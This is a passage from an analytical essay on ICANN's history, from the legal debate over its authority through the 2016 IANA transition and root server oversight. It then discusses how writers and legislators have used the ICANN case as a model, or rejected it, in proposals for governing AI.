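Joe Sims, who had drafted ICANN's charter with Postel, answered Froomkin in a 2002 article with Cynthia Bauerly. They argued that ICANN was a private body that coordinated the DNS through private contracts and exercised no government power. If they were right, both of Froomkin's claims would fail, because there was no agency rule to review and no public power to delegate.

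ICANN had defended itself in similar terms from the beginning. Froomkin quotes its statement that it had "only the power of the consensus that it represents", because the root server operators outside the government's control could point to another root whenever they liked. Esther Dyson, its first chairman, wrote that ICANN "governs the plumbing, not the people". Nobody had to register a domain name, and those who did agreed to the terms by contract.

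This description fits ICANN's dealings with the engineers well, but it does not fit the arbitration policy. The policy changed the legal position of millions of people who did not want it, to benefit trademark owners who were not parties to their contracts. Network Solutions was not won over by consensus either. The company resisted ICANN for a year and gave in after the department threatened to replace it. In the department's letter, written during the dispute, officials treated the company's recognition of ICANN as an obligation to the government. In *Form and Substance in Cyberspace*, his reply to Sims and Bauerly, Froomkin (2002) pressed this point and focused on the control that the government continued to assert. He proposed restricting ICANN to standards and technical coordination.

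Froomkin's prediction of what a court would do was weaker. By his own account, the Supreme Court had not decided a case on delegation to private groups for sixty years, and for a recent decision he had to rely on Texas's highest court, which had struck down the powers of a cotton growers' foundation set up to eradicate the boll weevil. The coal case also differed because mine owners who refused to join had to pay a prohibitive tax, while someone who disliked ICANN's terms could register under many national domains that did not use them. A national domain was a poor substitute for a business that needed a .com address, but having to use one was not a government penalty. His statutory claim was stronger, because the department said openly that it retained final policy control over the root. Even so, a registrant would have had to persuade a judge to review a decision that the department had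 never formally made. No court struck down the arrangement, and it lasted another sixteen years.

### The elections and their end

ICANN also needed a way to answer to internet users. Users were originally going to elect nine of its nineteen directors, but ICANN's staff and lawyers disliked the idea. Sims warned that "a determined minority", whether commercial, religious or regional, might capture the seats. ICANN reduced the number of elected seats to five, one for each region of the world. These seats would also disappear after two years unless the board acted to keep them.

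ICANN held the election online in October 2000. About 76,000 people completed registration, and some 34,000 voted. North Americans elected Karl Auerbach, an engineer and one of ICANN's most persistent critics. Europeans elected Andy Müller-Maguhn, a spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Auerbach later had to sue ICANN to inspect its corporate records, and a California court ruled for him in 2002.

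Both sides could find support in these results. The voters had elected directors whom the board would never have chosen, which was the purpose of the election. But only 34,000 people had voted, a tiny share of the world's internet users, and an organised group could have swung a region with a few thousand votes.

In February 2002 Stuart Lynn, ICANN's president, told the board that a purely private body could not do ICANN's job. ICANN had too little money, and many of the organisations it depended on, including most national registries and the root server operators, had not signed agreements with it. Lynn wanted governments to nominate a third of the board and the online elections to be abandoned.

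The board took only part of his advice. It rejected board seats for governments but gave their advisory committee more weight, and it replaced the elections with a nominating committee that would choose eight directors. Techdirt's *Joe Sims Responds To John Gilmore* (2002) complained that Sims, who was publicly defending ICANN that summer, never explained why ending the elections made sense. The elected directors left in 2003, and internet users have not voted directly for ICANN's board since.

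### Release, 2014–2016

Without elections, the Commerce Department was the main outside body that could discipline ICANN. Froomkin had warned that if the department gave up the root completely, his legal objections would disappear, but little except the directors' good sense would keep ICANN within its limits.

NTIA announced on 14 March 2014 that it intended to give up its oversight of the IANA functions, and presented this as the last step of the privatisation begun in 1998. The timing owed much to Edward Snowden, the intelligence contractor whose 2013 disclosures of American surveillance had made the US government's special role harder to defend abroad. In October 2013 the heads of ICANN and the main technical organisations had jointly called for the IANA functions to become more international, and several governments were again pressing for a United Nations body to take charge.

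NTIA asked ICANN to organise the drafting of a plan. The plan had to have broad support, strengthen the multistakeholder model, keep the DNS secure and stable, meet the needs of IANA's customers, and preserve an open internet. NTIA also said it would reject any plan that replaced its role with a government-led or intergovernmental organisation.

Critics in the United States raised Froomkin's worry again. The economists Thomas Lenard and Larry White warned about the "loss of external accountability", and ICANN's chairman, Steve Crocker, replied point by point in *ICANN Chair Responds to TPI’s ICANN Accountability Concerns*. The people drafting the plan shared enough of this concern to spend two years on it. They rewrote ICANN's bylaws to let a group of its constituent bodies, called the Empowered Community, remove directors, reject budgets and veto bylaw changes. The new bylaws also let an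 independent panel issue binding rulings when ICANN broke its own rules. ICANN also moved IANA's work into a separate affiliate, which the community could take away from ICANN.

Four state attorneys general sued to stop the handover, arguing among other things that the government was giving away its property without the consent of Congress. According to Froomkin, the General Accounting Office had taken the view in 2000 that a permanent transfer would require legislation. Its successor, the Government Accountability Office, reconsidered the issue in September 2016 and concluded that the root zone file was unlikely to be government property. According to Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector*, a judge in Texas rejected the states' challenge on the afternoon of 30 September, and the IANA contract expired at midnight.

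From then on, ICANN sent changes to the root directly to VeriSign under a contract between them, and the department no longer approved the changes. But the department kept its own agreement with VeriSign, which still limits the wholesale price of .com names.

### ICANN without the contract

The first large public test of the new arrangement was the proposed sale of the .org registry. In November 2019, the Internet Society agreed to sell the nonprofit that ran the domain to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Charities and campaign groups, the main users of .org, feared higher prices and a weaker defence against censorship. ICANN could withhold consent to the sale under its contract with the registry.

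The Empowered Community's new powers did not extend to the sale of a registry. California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, had authority over ICANN because it was a California nonprofit corporation. He demanded documents in January 2020, and on 15 April he urged ICANN to reject the sale, citing the public purposes in its articles of incorporation. Two weeks later the board refused consent. It objected to turning a nonprofit registry into a business carrying $360 million of debt, and acknowledged taking Becerra's letter into account. The board might have refused anyway, since opposition had been growing for months. But ICANN's incorporation in California still allowed an American official to put pressure on it after the federal government had ended its oversight. The European Commission had worried in 1998 about the legal effect of incorporating ICANN in the United States.

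Ukraine's government also tested ICANN's independence on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, by asking it to revoke .ru and Russia's other national domains and to shut down the root servers in Russia. Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, refused within days, saying that ICANN's job was to keep the internet working, that its policies gave it no power to disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative, and that it could not take sides.

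If the request had come before 2016, ICANN would have needed the Commerce Department's written approval to remove .ru, and any decision would have looked like American foreign policy. After the transition, Marby could refuse on behalf of ICANN alone. The case is weaker evidence that ICANN could resist the United States, because the American government did not publicly ask it to remove the domains.

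ICANN has still not settled its relationship with the root server operators, whom Postel had recruited on trust. Twelve organisations run the thirteen servers, with no agreed procedure for appointing a new operator or removing a bad one. A working group of operators and other ICANN participants spent six years on a plan and approved it by consensus in February 2026. The plan would create a council with 24 votes, half for the operators and the rest divided equally between the national and the generic registries. According to RIPE NCC (2025), the European address registry and a root server operator, the council would monitor performance, manage money and decide who could run a root server.

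The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which had welcomed the Green Paper in 1998, opposed the plan for overseeing the root server operators. Its comment on an earlier version had supported the general aim but warned that there was too little detail on accountability and transparency (IAB 2025). In a much sharper submission to ICANN's board on 15 October 2026, the IAB argued that the council could not hold the operators to account, yet would offer them funding and a virtually guaranteed future (summarised in the German newsletter Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server*).

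The engineers asked for six changes before anyone set up the council. Internet users, governments, the address registries and the engineers' own bodies should have seats, and the operators, the registries and these other groups should carry equal weight. No organisation should vote twice, as VeriSign could because it runs two root servers as well as .com. An independent panel should hear appeals over the appointment, suspension or removal of operators. The council should answer to the community much as ICANN's board does, and its funding should be fixed in advance. The engineers warned that if ICANN adopted the plan unchanged, it would cast doubt on the legitimacy of the multistakeholder model for the root servers.

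Their objection to the voting is persuasive, because operators would hold half the votes and could block the removal of one of their own. Giving outsiders more votes would create another problem. The CircleID opinion article *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?* warned that the council could take away the US government's role in running root servers and so bring ICANN into conflict with the Trump administration. Federal agencies run three of the thirteen servers, which would give them three of the 24 votes. ICANN's board was still considering the plan in October 2026.

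## How writers on AI governance use the ICANN case

In July 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, named ICANN, alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency, as a possible model for governing AI worldwide, in remarks quoted in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024). The two bodies are nearly opposites, because governments run the atomic agency, while NTIA barred them from voting in ICANN. Anyone who wanted to copy ICANN would have to choose between the body that the Commerce Department supervised until 2016 and the independent one it has been since.

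### Cooperation and shared resources

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, uses three historical examples in her book *AI Needs You* (2024): the early internet, the space race and Britain's regulation of in vitro fertilisation. She concludes from them that democratic societies can steer a new technology if politicians lead and citizens take part. According to *Silicon Sovereigns*, by the law professor Chesterman (2026), Harding credits ICANN's success to "unglamorous efforts by normal people in meeting rooms trying to make things work".

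Such people took part in the Forum's meetings, but Postel and his lawyer wrote the charter, and Network Solutions accepted ICANN only under pressure from the Commerce Department. Harding's claim about political leadership is better supported, since President Clinton began the process with an order, although Congress never voted on the plan.

Chesterman finds her examples curious choices for an argument about public participation. He writes that the internet's openness encouraged innovation but also let companies build tools for surveillance and for replacing workers. He would have preferred her to discuss the limits on weapons of mass destruction, or public utilities such as water and electricity. His complaint is a little unfair to ICANN, which never had authority over what people built on the internet. But anyone who wants to govern AI's effects on jobs or privacy will learn little from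 a body that stayed out of such questions.

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, also counts ICANN as a success, on more theoretical grounds. He starts from eight principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom identified in communities that share a resource, such as a fishery, without ruining it. They include clear boundaries, rules that users can help change, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that grow with repeated offences. Harré wants organisations to govern autonomous AI systems by rules of this kind, and he offers ICANN as an example of such rules already working globally.

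Harré uses a prisoner's dilemma to show how growing penalties work. If both players cooperate, each serves one year in jail. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three years. If both defect, each serves two. Defecting therefore saves a player one year, whatever the other player does. Harré then adds a penalty of *λk* years for defecting, where *k* counts the player's defections and *λ* sets the severity. Once *λk* exceeds one, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. With a penalty of six months per defection, this happens when the count reaches three.

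ICANN does not fit this example well. Harré lists sanctions ranging from community pressure to the removal of directors, which fall on the people who govern ICANN rather than on companies that break the rules. The community gained the power to remove directors only in 2016. Until then the main outside check was the Commerce Department, whose role is hard to reconcile with Ostrom's principle that outside authorities should respect users' right to govern themselves.

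Harré describes the 2016 transition as a case of an institution evolving under selection pressure. In his model, a set of rules spreads through a population of organisations when it performs better than average. There is only one ICANN, so its performance is the average, and the model predicts no change. Snowden's disclosures and the demands of other governments explain the transition better.

### The missing root zone

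Milton Mueller has drawn both encouragement and a warning from ICANN's history. His 2025 book, *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*, offers the encouragement. According to Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, he argues that governments often turn technologies into weapons or use them for surveillance, and that ICANN shows people outside government can manage critical infrastructure responsibly. He admits that ICANN makes policy slowly and that the attempted sale of .org exposed accountability problems. Still, he wants AI policy to begin from "a more confident vision of human-technical possibilities, as happened in 1998". He would consider industry self-regulation and new transnational bodies before relying on tighter national controls.

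He had been much less encouraging a year earlier, in the keynote published by the Internet Governance Project. He said he laughed when the United Nations, think tanks or companies called for global governance of AI, because he could not see what leverage they would have. AI has "no centralized root zone", he said, and no equivalent of the Nash equilibrium that keeps everyone on one set of names.

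Staying with the common root in 1998 was a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could gain by being the only one to leave. Hardly any users could reach a rival root, so companies and governments that disliked ICANN had a reason to stay and argue about how to run the common one. An AI developer has no such reason to stay with a global AI body, since its model works just as well without the body's approval.

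Mueller added that domain names were a new resource and that only one national government had authority over them. AI already matters to armies and intelligence agencies, which are unlikely to give up control of it. Even with its advantages, he said, ICANN was "a mess for its first 12 years".

The events of 1998 support most of this. Postel could not add a single domain without the government's root servers, and fear of splitting the internet held everyone back. But the equilibrium explains only why people stayed on one root. To get them to accept ICANN as its manager, the Commerce Department needed its power over Network Solutions.

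Chesterman sees no similar combination in AI. He argues that users have an interest in restraining AI companies but little leverage, while the companies have leverage but little interest in restraining themselves. A government might gain leverage by controlling advanced chips or data centres, but it would have to keep compelling developers to comply, because they would not face the loss that a rival root faced. Copying also makes AI harder to control. Mueller told Hendrix (2025), in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*, that countries may object to the Chinese model DeepSeek but it spreads anyway because anybody can copy it.

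Mueller's two positions are compatible. In the keynote he denied that the world would agree on one institution for AI, and in the book he recommends trying several kinds of non-state governance, which could be small and overlapping. In the keynote he also sketched such an arrangement for social media, in which platforms, fact-checkers and volunteers rely mostly on reputation and cooperation, and governments step in to prosecute crimes.

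But the keynote weakens much of the case for the book's optimism. If the single root gave ICANN's critics a reason to stay, ICANN's survival is poor evidence that a private body could succeed where critics have no such reason. Mueller seems aware of this problem. He told Hendrix that he did not expect a solution from nation-states or from an agreement among them. He also doubted that purely private institutions could impose hard regulation, and said, "I don't know where that's going."

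### Sharing power without copying ICANN

Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford who serves on ICANN's nominating committee, rejected ICANN as a model for AI in March 2026. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, he attributes ICANN's creation to a rare coincidence, when the internet was becoming commercial, the US government wanted to stop managing its names and numbers, and engineers had spent years debating how to run it. Names also had to be unique, so registries could charge for them, and the fees gave ICANN a steady income that helped pay for open participation. This income took time to arrive, and in 1999 ICANN's president called the organization broke.

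Mok also objects that people wanted a single internet, while almost nobody wants a single AI. Users want competing products, and many governments see a national AI industry as a way to protect their languages and independence. He would keep ICANN's sharing of power. He says ICANN included civil society from the beginning, however imperfectly, whereas companies and governments already dominate AI.

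Sophia Bekele replied in *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, published on CircleID. The IRP is the Independent Review Process, in which an outside panel decides whether ICANN has broken its own rules. Bekele has a personal stake because she founded DotConnectAfrica, which fought ICANN over the .africa domain. The panel in that case found that ICANN's board had violated its bylaws, but she says a legal doctrine then kept her evidence of staff misconduct from reaching trial. In another case, the applicant for .inc, .llc and .llp won its review and $235,000 in fees but did not get the domains.

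Bekele's examples show that an institution can let outsiders speak, and even lose to them before an independent panel, without changing its original decision. Mok's defence of participation does not address this problem. DotConnectAfrica's case began before the 2016 bylaws made the panel's rulings binding, but even a binding ruling that the board broke the rules does not necessarily give the winner a domain. Bekele wants any AI institution to have a forum that can examine staff conduct as well as board decisions, and she wants developing countries to help write its rules.

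Bekele was wrong about Mok's position, however. She wrote that he was holding up ICANN as a potential model, but he objected in the comments that he had argued the opposite. He accepted that her examples were "no doubt true". She answered with a passage that she said came from Mok's LinkedIn page in July 2024. It opens with words that Axios attributed to Altman that month, so Mok was probably quoting Altman.

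*AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) responds to a call that more than 30 mostly European countries signed in September 2026. They asked for mandatory testing of advanced AI before release and proposed exploring a new international institution. Komaitis supports the testing but has doubts about the institution. He argues that no single body governed the internet, because engineers wrote the standards in one organisation, regional registries handed out addresses, and ICANN coordinated names.

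Komaitis's best example comes from computer security. In 1988 a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet, and the response was fragmented. Governments, companies and universities later built their own response teams, and from 1990 an association called FIRST helped them share information. He wants the new AI safety institutes to work similarly. An institute in Nairobi might find risks in a local language that a Silicon Valley company had missed, and common test methods would let an institute in London check the result.

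The root was the exception to this distributed control, because one company edited the root file and, until 2016, one government department approved the changes. AI may have the same weakness, because an institute in Nairobi can test an unreleased model only if its developer grants access, whereas a security team could usually inspect the network it worked for. Komaitis lists controlled access among the things his network would need. A government would probably have to require developers to grant it, so his proposal depends more on state power than the comparison with the internet suggests.

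### The .agent domain

Esther Dyson, ICANN's first chairman, wants to use the DNS itself to make AI agents accountable. These programs act for people, for example by booking flights or negotiating contracts. In *Know your .agent!*, Dyson (2026) argues that punishing an AI is pointless, because it does not fear death and anyone can copy it, and that it is better to link each agent to a person or organisation that can suffer consequences. She supports the Agent Community Foundation, a nonprofit that has applied to run a new top-level domain, .agent, and would require this link from everyone who registers a name. She says she advises the foundation but has no financial interest.

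Dyson says the answer to whether ICANN should be a model for AI governance is "complicated". She thinks it is useful infrastructure but a lax regulator, because it leaves most rules about who may register a name to the registries. Anyone can buy a .org name, for example, although many people assume that the owner is a nonprofit. The committee that was supposed to represent ordinary users struggled to interest them. Her plan therefore uses ICANN as a foundation and leaves regulation to a registry, which she compares to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the agency that makes American public companies disclose their accounts. She would also require registrants to buy liability insurance, because insurers would then have a financial reason to check them.

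In *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took* (Nemethi, 2026), the foundation's founder describes the application he submitted on 12 August 2026, shortly before the deadline, with answers to 225 questions. The foundation proposes to write its rules into the registry's contract with ICANN. Each name would belong to an identified person or organisation that accepted responsibility for the agents using it, and anyone dealing with an agent could check that someone had accepted responsibility for it. The owner's identity could stay private until it needed to be revealed. If ICANN approved these terms, its compliance staff could enforce them, and a later operator of the registry could not quietly drop them.

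ICANN used the same chain of contracts to impose trademark arbitration in 1999. Froomkin's objection to that policy would have less force against the .agent plan, because a business could hardly avoid .com, whereas nobody needs a .agent name to run an agent. But that also means a fraudster could use another domain, so the plan protects the public only if people learn to distrust agents without a .agent name. Dyson expects owners to use .agent names for agents they sell mostly to individuals and small businesses, and thinks larger buyers will rely on their own contracts. She presents the plan as one contribution among many.

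The foundation also has to win the .agent domain. The application fee is $227,000, according to Agent Community's *CPE, auctions, and the 2026 gTLD round*, and Dyson put the full cost at $500,000 or more. When ICANN published the applications on 7 October, .agent had thirteen applicants, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's registry company, according to CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs*. CircleID's *From Apps to Agents* calls .agent the most contested name in the round. In May, Dyson had said that OpenAI and other large AI companies had not yet endorsed the foundation, but that some were considering doing so.

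Because the foundation applied on behalf of a community, it can ask for priority over commercial bidders. An independent panel would score the application against four criteria, and Agent Community's *One piece of the trusted-agent puzzle* gives the passing mark as 12 out of 16. If the application fails, the domain could go to auction, where the foundation would have little chance of outbidding OpenAI or Meta. Nemethi says that nearly 30,000 people and organisations have joined the community, but the panel will make its own checks.

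On 17 November ICANN confirmed which applications would proceed and began evaluating the proposed names. CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation* reports that evaluators will consider public comments submitted before 16 March 2027. Nemethi expects the community evaluation in 2027, so ICANN has yet to decide whether a nonprofit will write the rules, or one of the companies whose agents the nonprofit hopes to register.

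### Private verifiers or a public regulator

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, is closer to the 1998 arrangement, because the state would authorise private bodies to oversee an industry. Under the original bill, the attorney general would designate one or more "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Each would set out its plan for assessing AI models and reducing serious risks, and could then certify developers that met its standards. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would have a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage caused by its AI. The bill did not become law in 2025. Later bills call similar bodies independent verification organisations.

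SB 813 uses the word "multistakeholder", as ICANN's defenders do, but does not mention ICANN. The Commerce Department chose one corporation, without legislation and without saying how it would judge between rival applicants. Under SB 813, California's legislature would set the criteria in advance, and the attorney general could designate several organisations and revoke a designation. The bill also offers an answer to Mueller's objection, since fear of lawsuits would give developers a reason to join even without a root zone. A company that did not expect to lose in court would therefore have little reason to join.

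Competition among verifiers could also recreate the bias that Froomkin saw in ICANN's arbitration policy, which let trademark owners choose who heard their cases. AI developers would have similar influence if they could choose their verifier, unless the attorney general removed lenient verifiers.

Three proposals in Congress from late 2026 would give the work to a public regulator inside the Commerce Department, the department that handed internet names to ICANN. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators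 inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harmed third parties through unintended actions, whereas SB 813 would have given certified developers more protection from lawsuits.

None of the three was law on 4 December 2026. Under all of them, federal officials would make the final decision to block a model, and those officials normally have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act and defend their decisions in court. Froomkin's main complaint about ICANN was that the Commerce Department had avoided both requirements by acting through a private corporation.
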